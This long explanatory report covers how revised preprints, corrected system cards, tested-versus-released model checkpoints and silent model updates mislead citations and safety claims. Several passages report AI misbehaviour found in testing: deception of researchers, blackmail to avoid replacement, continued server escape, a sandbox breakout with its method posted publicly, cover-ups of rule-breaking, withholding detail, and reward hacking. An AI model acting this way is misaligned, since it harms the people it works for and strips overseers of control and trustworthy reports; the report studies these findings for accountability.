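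Betley and colleagues themselves report that asking for answers as Python code raises the rate, even in models that had shown no effect before. They treat this as a finding about when misalignment appears, while the commenter considers it a way of inflating the numbers. The objection is a good reason not to read 20% or 50% as the rate in ordinary use, since both come from a few questions that the researchers picked, with GPT-4o as the grader. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the effect exists, because Turner and colleagues got much higher rates with other training data.

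Researchers are still studying the limits. In July 2026, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) described emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 as "method-conditional". Drake and Eberstadt warn that they studied one model family and that some results rest on a single training run.

A similarity score would probably show more change in the Nature article than in the drift paper, although the drift paper's results changed more. The Nature article shares little text with the preprint but confirms its main finding. The drift paper kept its title, its conclusion and many of its sentences, but its best-known number changed from 2.4% to 51.1%.

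### Corrections in company reports

Readers of system cards depend on whatever list of changes the company provides. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a short list on its second page. On July 16, 2025, the company added a footnote and fixed some formatting and punctuation. On September 2, it corrected the results of Claude Code Impossible Tasks, one of its tests for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task.

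Anthropic had already published the right figures on August 5, in an addendum about the next model, Claude Opus 4.1. For four weeks, two of Anthropic's official documents gave different figures for the same test, and the wrong ones were in the main card for the models concerned. That card had been out since May, so anyone who quoted its results for this test over the summer was probably quoting an error.

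The mistake seems unlikely to have affected the release. Anthropic chose the level of safeguards for the two models based on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and it reports reward hacking in a separate chapter. The mistake could instead have misled outsiders comparing how often different models cheat.

The list discloses the error but gives few details. The September entry refers the reader to a footnote and includes neither the old figures nor the new ones. The July entry describes the change of punctuation but not the subject of the new footnote. As with OpenAI's HealthBench correction, readers need a copy of the earlier file to see how much the scores changed.

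Change lists also can't provide a revision rate like the ones for arXiv, because they contain only the changes a company decided to record. The corrected Claude 4 card still has the date May 2025 on its cover, so two people who cite "the May 2025 system card" may have read different results for the same test.

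## Which version does a citation refer to?

A reference to a preprint usually gives the authors, title, year and arXiv number, but not the version. A reader who follows it therefore opens the newest version, which the citing author may never have seen.

The problem is older than online preprints. Andernach (1998), in *Library & Information Services*, complained that astronomers who quoted a preprint would most likely miss any changes made before publication. Sometimes the passage they had relied on was changed or removed.

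### Where the links lead

arXiv gives every paper an arXiv number and a DOI, a permanent code that publishers and databases use to identify a work. All versions of a paper share one DOI, which links to the newest version. bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, does the same. According to bioRxiv's *Understanding DOIs for preprints* (2025), the "vast majority" of citations across preprint servers don't specify a version. Most preprints have only one version, so the omission is often harmless.

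A database that counts citations by DOI can't separate citations of v1 from citations of v3. Some databases also merge the preprint with the published article. To tell citations of the preprint from citations of the article, *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) had to search the raw text of each reference for an arXiv number or a DOI. Most citations made after publication referred to the published article, but some still referred to the preprint.

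arXiv recommends citing the version number and date, but the "Cite as" line on its pages gives the form without a version first. Some users prefer that form. Ben, who uses the reference manager JabRef, deletes the version number from every arXiv entry so that the link always opens the latest text. Gorbunov-Posadov (2021), in *Alive publication*, argues that an outdated version matters only to historians of science and to lawyers in disputes over who was first. That makes sense for readers who want the best current account of a subject. Readers who want to check a citation, however, need the text that the citing author used.

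| Form of citation | What the reader opens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv number or DOI without a version | The newest version | The cited passage may have changed |
| arXiv number with a version | The version the author cited | The reader may overlook a later correction |
| Published article | The journal's or conference's text | Later arXiv versions may not appear there |

The risk in the last row is easy to miss because people tend to assume the published article is the final version. Gorbunov-Posadov cites a physics paper whose third arXiv version appeared in a journal in 2018. The authors posted a fourth version on arXiv in October 2019, but the "Check for updates" button on the journal's page wrongly showed that there was nothing newer, because the journal had not registered the arXiv revision.

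### Three ways a citation can go wrong

A recent paper about citations illustrates the problem. In January, İlter (2026) reported in *The 17% Gap* on an automated check of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research. The program could not trace 17.0% of them to any existing work, and İlter blamed AI writing tools for part of this. In November, after a reader's question, İlter posted a second version under a new title, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* It withdraws the 17.0% figure and puts the rate of fabricated references at about 0.14%.

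Most of the references that seemed not to exist were errors made by the first checking program when it extracted references from PDF files. It often joined an identifier to the words that followed, which produced a broken link. Of the 939 references it flagged, 652 were real works, and another 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables and captions. None of the 939 was a confirmed fabrication. The re-check found 13 references that were fabricated or probably fabricated, nine of them in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing.

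A paper from March 2026 might cite İlter, without a version number, for the claim that the rate had settled into an "equilibrium of decay". A reader who follows the reference in December would find a paper with a different title that lists the claim as withdrawn. The citing author described v1 accurately, but the later version no longer supports the sentence. A reference to v1 would at least let the reader confirm that the author hadn't misread the paper.

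Someone who still repeats the 17.0% figure in December 2026 makes a different mistake. Adding "v1" to the reference would make the citation exact, but the number would still be wrong. At a rate of 17.0%, a survey with 100 references would have 17 bad ones, while at 0.14% there would be one bad reference in about seven such surveys. A writer could make the same mistake with the ChatGPT drift paper's original figure of 2.4%.

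Authors who copy a number from a secondary source are especially likely to repeat an outdated one, because they never open the page that has the correction. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that authors copy a substantial fraction of citations from secondary sources without consulting the original.

Authors can also cite a preprint when a reviewed version exists. For example, readers of a 2026 paper that cites only the February 2025 preprint on emergent misalignment won't learn from the citation that the work later passed review at ICML. This is usually the mildest of the three faults, since the preprint may contain the same text as the reviewed version. Citing the team's Nature article instead wouldn't fix the problem, because that article consists mostly of new experiments.

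Which version a citation refers to matters if the versions differ. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of how machine learning papers in social computing describe their training data, compared arXiv copies with published versions. Among 57 papers from refereed conferences, the arXiv copy matched the published text in 40 cases and was an earlier, different text in the other 17, or about 30%.

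Software can flag such references, but someone has to judge which warnings matter. The program RefChecker issued 19 warnings when it checked 26 references in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of how Claude Opus 5 treats false claims. Manual review traced all 19 to differences between preprint and published records or between names for the same journal or conference, and found no unresolved errors.

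### Finding the published version

No study appears to have counted how often AI safety papers, or machine learning papers in general, cite outdated versions. Counting would be laborious because, when a reference names no version, a researcher would have to compare the citing sentence with every version of the source and often guess which one the citing author had read.

Readers can have trouble finding out whether a preprint has been published. arXiv asks authors to add the DOI or journal reference of the published article, but many don't. Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich (2023), in *PreprintResolver*, found that 78% of computer science preprints had neither, compared with 23% in physics. They built a tool, also called PreprintResolver, to find the missing publication details.

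The user enters an arXiv number, and the tool fetches the paper's latest title, its authors and any DOI from arXiv. It then searches the literature databases DBLP, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If a database already links the arXiv number to a publication, the tool applies only light checks, since titles and author lists can change before publication. Otherwise, the two titles must differ by less than 5% of the length of the longer one, and more than 70% of the authors must match. The tool returns a reference that the user can paste into a bibliography.

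Bloch and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random computer science preprints from before 2022 that had no publication information. It found a published version for 603 of them. DBLP contributed the most matches (511) and OpenAlex the fewest (299), but each database found some papers that the others missed.

Bloch and colleagues then checked 100 of the 603 by hand and found at least one plausible match for each. For nine, the tool had returned two different results, and in three of those nine at least one result was wrong or untraceable. They therefore recommend the tool more for single requests that a person reviews than for processing long lists.

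About 76% of the computer science preprints from before 2022 lacked publication information. If 60% of those had been published, roughly 46% of all computer science preprints from that period had a published version missing from arXiv's structured record. The true share may be higher, because the tool can miss papers that changed their titles. However, 46 of the 100 preprints checked by hand named the journal or conference in arXiv's free-text comments, so an attentive reader could often have found it without the tool.

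PreprintResolver measures how many preprints could mislead an author in this way, but not how many authors cite the wrong version. Xu and colleagues' survey suggests that many wouldn't notice the mistake. Among the 94 researchers who gave valid answers, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting ready-made references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

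Xu and colleagues also ran an automated check on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences. They found invalid citations in 604 papers (1.07%). But their program compares only titles, because it is meant to find works that don't exist or can't be traced. A citation for a withdrawn number therefore passes if the paper's title is real.

### What happens after a retraction

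The closest evidence comes from research on retractions, which are journals' formal notices not to rely on an article. Most of this research is biomedical. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider of articles in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. When these articles cited a paper after its retraction, only 5.4% of the citing passages mentioned the retraction.

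Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex had records for 397, and for 212 of those (53%) it listed at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had only one of these late citations, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

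Some late citations could be warnings or criticism. Gracia had an AI model try to read a small number of them, but publishers' sites blocked many attempts. Of the 24 citations it confirmed, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted results. Gracia presents these as individual cases because the reading failed the study's quality check.

Retractions reduce citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with other papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that. Even then, they received about two citations each per year.

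Readers may be less likely to learn of a change to a preprint than of a retraction, because nobody issues a notice when a preprint is revised. OpenAlex marked 392 of Gracia's 397 papers as retracted, so software can warn an author about them. When authors correct a number on arXiv, the server adds a version, but databases get no comparable label showing that a result has changed. Lin and colleagues note that arXiv's daily mailing stops listing revisions after version 5. A revised paper may also be sound apart from one table, so a reader has little reason to suspect an error.

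They may also fare better, because an ordinary arXiv link opens the corrected text, and even a reader who opens v1 directly can reach the correction in one click. But this doesn't help authors who copy a figure from another paper without opening the source. Without a count of outdated citations, it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

### Corrected errors in AI training data

Many researchers now use language models to find or summarise papers. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 87.2% of respondents used AI tools somewhere in their work. A model trained on v1 of a paper but not v2 may answer without opening any link and repeat a claim that v2 withdrew.

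Gracia ran a similar test with official corrections to European Union law. The French text of one directive, for example, originally required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", and the correction changed this to two years. In EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal language models, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) were uncorrected. The dataset's compilers had collected the laws as first published, and Gracia found none of the separate correction notices in the files checked.

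Gracia estimates that peS2o, a large collection of research papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of the retracted papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

To test how models handle such errors, Gracia asked five models 59 questions about seriously flawed legal passages, without supplying any documents. More than half of the answers gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the 127 answers that gave one or the other, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version.

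This doesn't prove that the errors came from the training data. In a separate test, a model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources showed no stronger preference for the erroneous text than the general model it was built from. The five question-answering models were open-weight and well behind today's strongest, and one AI model did almost all the judging. Gracia did not test revised preprints.

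The last experiment is the most useful for people who build literature tools. Gracia showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and the smallest was correct 65% of the time. The labels made this test easy, but the result suggests that a literature tool should give the model each paper's version number and date along with its text.

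## Is the model that was safety-tested the model that was released?

A reader who has the right version of a system card still needs to know which version of the model the testers used. It often differs slightly from the released version, because careful testing takes weeks and developers keep training the model until shortly before release.

### Why testers get earlier checkpoints

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tests a model. Staff first set up access to the model, which involves extra security controls and an unfamiliar interface if the model is unreleased. They try out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory that takes a day, but the software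 often breaks or a task needs repair. Finally, programs and people look for runs in which the model cheated, and reviewers decide how to re-score them. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

A developer that wanted every outside test to cover the final weights would have to leave the model untouched during testing and then release it unchanged. But much of the testing is meant to guide changes to the model. While training Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic passed test results to its fine-tuning staff so that they could correct problems. Early candidates readily planned terrorist attacks when the system prompt told them to. The company had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the training. It put the dataset back and made several other changes. The results that prompted these corrections therefore describe an earlier checkpoint than the corrected model.

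Compared with the version the testers saw, the released model may be more capable, less capable or better behaved. Each of these has happened.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on December 5, 2024. OpenAI (2024) warned in the system card that figures for the model in production might "vary slightly", but did not mention that it had tested two checkpoints. Readers noticed that o1 scored below its preview version on some tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange and argued that the omission defeated the purpose of a system card.

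On December 19, two weeks after the release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about which checkpoints were tested. In the current card, OpenAI (2024) names the two checkpoints `o1-near-final-checkpoint` and `o1-dec5-release`. Outside testers used the near-final checkpoint, as did OpenAI in its own tests for dangerous capabilities. The tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks, written reasoning and different languages used the released one. OpenAI considers the earlier results still applicable, because the base model was the same and the later training brought only incremental improvements in following instructions and formats.

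By this account, Mowshowitz's criticism went too far in places. The refusal scores came from the released model, although Mowshowitz believed that even these came from an old checkpoint. The released model therefore did score slightly lower than o1-preview on OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, with 92% of its answers safe against 93.4%. METR's work was apparently among the outside tests on the near-final checkpoint, although Mowshowitz assumed that METR had tested the final o1. These were fair guesses at the time, since Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI for clarification on December 11 and had no substantive answer two days later.

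The corrected card still has gaps and inconsistencies. OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive, but describes the responses as coming from o1-preview. According to the added section, they should have come from the December 5 release. The appendix includes transcripts from a model called o1-redteam, which isn't on the list of checkpoints. The card also doesn't cover an improved o1 that OpenAI launched on December 17, before it explained which o1 it had tested. The web page still has "Updated: December 5, 2024" at the top.

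Whether the mismatch mattered depends mainly on how much instruction-following affects these tests, and it probably affects them a good deal. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were likely spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly. A checkpoint that follows instructions better should fail less often for such reasons, so the published scores probably understate what the released o1 could do. Roon wrote that these tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, and an underestimate could make a dangerous model look safe.

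The release decision was probably still sound. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed the company to deploy a model rated "medium" or below for each type of risk. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Only a "high" rating would have blocked the release, and even Mowshowitz would have been surprised by one.

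OpenAI's reporting improved quickly. The *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025 for the company's next reasoning model, named both the near-final checkpoint and the launched one. Red teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour) and two persuasion studies with human participants used the near-final checkpoint, and all other tests used the launched model.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

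Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic.

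Anthropic published this advice in the system card with an explanation. It had not yet corrected the snapshot's severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts, and most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". None used a prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic thinks this "largely but not entirely" explains the findings. It also notes that the scenarios were artificial, with company names such as SocialMedia Co., but it still found the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

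Anthropic has no results from Apollo's tests on the final Claude Opus 4. It believes the final model behaves roughly like other deployed models in such situations, based mainly on its own automated audits, which included similar scenarios. Anthropic's explanation of the fault is plausible, since it had seen the same fault in its own testing and had traced part of it to the missing dataset. But the evidence that Anthropic's correction worked comes from Anthropic itself, and rerunning Apollo's tests would have been the obvious way to check it.

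Some related behaviour remained in the released model. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, even when its replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model no other way to survive. The final model also generally continued an escape from the company's servers if it believed the escape was already under way. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and says the behaviour is "still largely present". Apollo's advice is not a verdict on the released model, but Anthropic had not fixed everything by launch.

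### A preview of o3 that outscored the product

OpenAI's o3 is an example of a released model that scored lower than the version tested first. The figures come from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. It isn't a safety test, but the same organisation ran it on both versions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) has the results:

| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
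|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 76% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High compute | 88% |
| o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| o3, April 2025 | High reasoning | No reliable score |

Before rounding, the preview's scores were 75.7% and 87.5%. The preview's settings don't match the released model's, even where both are called "low". OpenAI told ARC Prize that customers could not buy as much computation per question as the preview had used.

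OpenAI confirmed that the production o3 was a different model from the December preview and that it had been tuned for chat and other products. The preview handled only text, while the production model also accepts images. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not directly train the production model on it. Any of these differences could have lowered the released model's score, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

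At the high reasoning setting, the public o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The puzzles it finished tended to be the easier ones, so this score can't be compared directly with the preview's 88%. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard and warned that it was unrepresentative.

Someone who used the December scores to prepare for o3's release would have expected a stronger model than the one released. When deciding on safeguards, overestimating a model is safer than underestimating it, but the same error would only have misled a customer or a forecaster.

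### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. On April 7, it announced the model and gave selected partners access so they could use it to secure important software. Outside organisations tested the model at different points during this period.

METR tested an early version in March. It estimated that the model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR added the result to its website on May 8, it labelled the model "early" and warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

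The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the first checkpoint as a step up from earlier models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported stronger results from a newer checkpoint that the institute received later. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint.

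| Cyber range | Earlier Mythos Preview | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The difference between three and six successes in ten attempts could be luck. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, a given version would have six or more of them about 18% of the time. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had done it before. AISI concludes that its estimates of leading models' abilities can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model.

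An early checkpoint and the April version were both called Mythos Preview, which caused confusion. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that this was roughly true of the early checkpoint, which some benchmarks had used. The April version was clearly better at turning known software weaknesses into working attacks. On an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI puts the April version about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

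METR's figure therefore probably understates how capable the partners' model was, though METR mostly tests software work and not cyberattacks alone. Judging the final Mythos Preview by an early checkpoint would also have made its behaviour look worse than it was. Anthropic reports that all the most severe incidents involved earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic later adjusted the training and has not seen the final version misbehave so severely.

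### Using the highest score from any snapshot

Anthropic designed its testing procedure for Claude 4 with this problem in mind. It tested several snapshots of each model, including ordinary ones with safety training, "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidates. It generally repeated every test on every snapshot, with extended reasoning on and off where possible. Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. To decide on safeguards, the company collected the scores from all the snapshots.

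For each area of risk, the method amounts to taking the highest score from any snapshot. Suppose three snapshots score 40%, 55% and 48% on a biology test and 60%, 50% and 57% on a hacking test. The decision rests on 55% for biology and 60% for hacking, although no single snapshot achieved both.

Chance raises this figure a little further. If five snapshots all have a true score of 50%, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest measured score will average about 53.5%. A company can reasonably leave this upward bias in when deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards, though a scientist comparing models would want to correct for it.

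The maximum across the tested snapshots is a safe upper estimate of the released model's capability only if the release is no more capable than the strongest snapshot and the tests bring out what the models can do. The o1 tests did not clearly meet the first condition, because the dangerous-capability results came only from a checkpoint that was probably weaker than the release. Helpful-only snapshots help meet the second, since a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge, but even they may hold back. On one evaluation about making influenza virus, Anthropic's helpful-only model still planned to hold back detail in around 2% of its reasoning transcripts.

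Finally, the testers must give the model as much computation and as good a set of tools as real users will have. The outside testers who examined an early Mythos Preview snapshot warned that its cyber performance was still rising when it hit their limit on the amount of text it could process, so they treated their results as a lower bound. Taking the highest of several such results gives a better lower bound, but the model may still be capable of more.

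Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the company's stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections, so it applied them as a precaution. Outsiders can't fully check the scores behind that judgement because the compiled results went to Anthropic's leadership and oversight bodies, while the system card mostly gives figures for the final model.

Behaviour is harder to bound in this way. Capabilities have a rough order, since a model that can complete a difficult hacking task can usually complete an easier one, but deceptive behaviours have no such fixed order. One snapshot may lie when a prompt threatens it with shutdown, and a later one may stop doing that but start hiding its mistakes in long coding sessions. The worst rate among the early snapshots therefore doesn't limit what later training can introduce. Helpful-only snapshots are also a poor guide to how often the product will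 deceive people, because Anthropic has removed some of the training that shapes such behaviour.

If developers train a model until it passes a test it had failed, the new score may reflect a general improvement or only better behaviour on that kind of test. Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it was probably being tested for safety, which makes a good result harder to interpret. A convincing retest would therefore include both the original scenarios and new ones that developers hadn't used in training.

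Rare behaviour also takes a lot of use to find. Anthropic estimates that early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and tried to cover it up in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The model passed a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic first deployed it internally. The company then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It concedes that its automated audits had struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. Anthropic has found no clear cover-ups by the final version, but that is less reassuring if the final version had not been used much.

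These incidents also show why tests of an early checkpoint can be the right evidence about risk inside the company. Anthropic's staff were already working with those versions, which had access to real systems, so the early checkpoints were in effect already deployed internally.

### Pro versions

OpenAI sells some of its models in a Pro version, which spends more computation on each question. Critics object when such a version comes out without its own system card. Mowshowitz raised this objection about o1 pro in December 2024, after finding no sign that OpenAI had tested it. OpenAI says its evaluations cover "the full family of o1 models", but it does not identify either of the two checkpoints it lists as o1 pro.

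If the Pro version has the same weights and safety training, its refusals and biases are likely to be similar, so a shared report is reasonable for those. The case is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, which extra computation can raise considerably. The o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 76% to 88% when OpenAI lifted the compute limit. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) on its cyber ranges and thinks that more would probably have improved the results.

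A Pro version therefore needs its own tests of dangerous capabilities, run with as much computation as customers can buy, though it may not need a full card. If a developer has already tested the standard model with that much computation, it could say so in a sentence.

### Models that never come out

Outsiders know least about models that developers test but decide not to release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the problem showed up in alignment tests, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain.

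*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

The decision is some evidence that safety tests can stop a launch, since OpenAI gave up a product it had been about to sell. But the public can't use the model, repeat the tests or find out how far it fell below OpenAI's standard. They also can't tell whether the fault lay in one checkpoint that more training might have corrected, or in how OpenAI had trained the model from the start. Deciding not to sell a model also doesn't rule out using it inside the company.

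Anthropic argues for publishing findings about a model even when the public can't use it. It wrote a full system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model without general release, to document the model and learn from it while developing later models and their safeguards. Anthropic also used the findings to urge its partners not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

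Other developers can also use such reports to look for the same faults in their own models, even though they can't confirm how often an early Mythos Preview misbehaved. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it deployed them. This admission is more credible than a reassurance would be, because it reflects badly on the company. Claims about dangerous capabilities deserve more suspicion, because calling a model too powerful to release is good advertising. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly for this reason, and Epoch AI could examine the claim only because outside testers and partner companies had used the model.

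Independent testers can sometimes get access to models before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. They concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge. METR also states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't repeat the tests, but they don't have to rely only on the company that built the model.

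## What happens to a result when the model changes or is withdrawn after release?

A test result can stop describing the product within weeks, even if the developer tested exactly the weights it released and named them in the system card. The company can change the software around the model, switch the model's name to newer weights, or shut the model down. Customers usually get notice of a shutdown, but they may never hear about the other changes.

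### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by layer. A company can alter the weights by training the model further or by quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run. It can also change the system prompt, the filters, the routing, the tools or the amount of computation per answer without altering the weights. Outsiders can see very little of this directly.

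| Layer | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Weights | Only the name the provider gives, unless the weights are public |
| Compression | The number format, at one of seven hosting companies (Together AI) |
| System prompt | Not the prompt in use, though a company may publish a copy |
| Filters | Sometimes a general description, but not the exact settings |
| Routing | Nothing in the API responses of the nine developers in the audit |

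A developer can openly change a model's weights while keeping its name. DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name `deepseek-chat` over 19 months and recorded them in its release notes. Customers who didn't read the notes could easily have thought they were using one model throughout.

Where a provider announces nothing, an outsider can send the same requests at intervals and compare the outcomes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, defines a simple statistic for this:

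D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the kind of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as an answer or a refusal. Suppose an update makes a model refuse 30 of 1,000 requests that it used to answer, and answer 30 that it used to refuse. The refusal rate stays the same, but D is 6% because 60 outcomes changed. The changes may be improvements, so someone has to look at the 60 requests. D also does not count a change from a good answer to a bad one, because both are answers.

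Randomness in a model's answers makes it harder to tell whether the model has changed. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs of that request will give different results half the time, even if the model is the same. A tester therefore needs to compare how often answers differ between two dates with how often they differ between two runs on the same day.

Even a clear difference doesn't show which layer caused it, because of the credit assignment problem described earlier. Comparing two routes to the same model sometimes narrows down the cause. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so if a request fails only on Azure, the filter probably blocked it.

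The effects of compression may be especially easy to miss. Tech Policy Press reports that compressed models look harmless on standard tests, but that one gave unprompted stereotypes in 24–27% of its answers to open questions, as scored by another model. The rate barely varied with the degree of compression, so the relevant comparison is with the uncompressed model.

### Can outsiders match the served model to its safety tests?

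Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain of custody at nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They scored each company on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points (23), but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Meta came last with 8 points, though the researchers could check less there because its API was open only to some users for part of the study.

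| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents fixed snapshots | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names a fixed, callable snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9 |
| States which dated snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
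| Lets outsiders match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish safety tests. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports detailed results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Customers use the dated snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but OpenAI doesn't state in the card which snapshot produced which results. OpenAI plans to shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on December 11, 2026, after which outsiders won't be able to compare its behaviour with the reported results.

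Anthropic comes closest to reporting results for the same model it releases. Its newer model names refer to fixed snapshots, and it says in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it tested the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability figures in that card are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, so Abraham and Bucknall gave the company only partial credit.

A reader who trusts Anthropic can already connect most of that card to the model. Outsiders can't check the connection, because the model name in an API response is only the provider's claim. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

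They found that Replicate, one of seven companies they examined that host other developers' models, came closest to a technical solution. Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the identical version. Customers can't inspect Replicate's computers, so they still have to trust it to run the version they request, but this is much better than relying on a name that can later refer to a different version.

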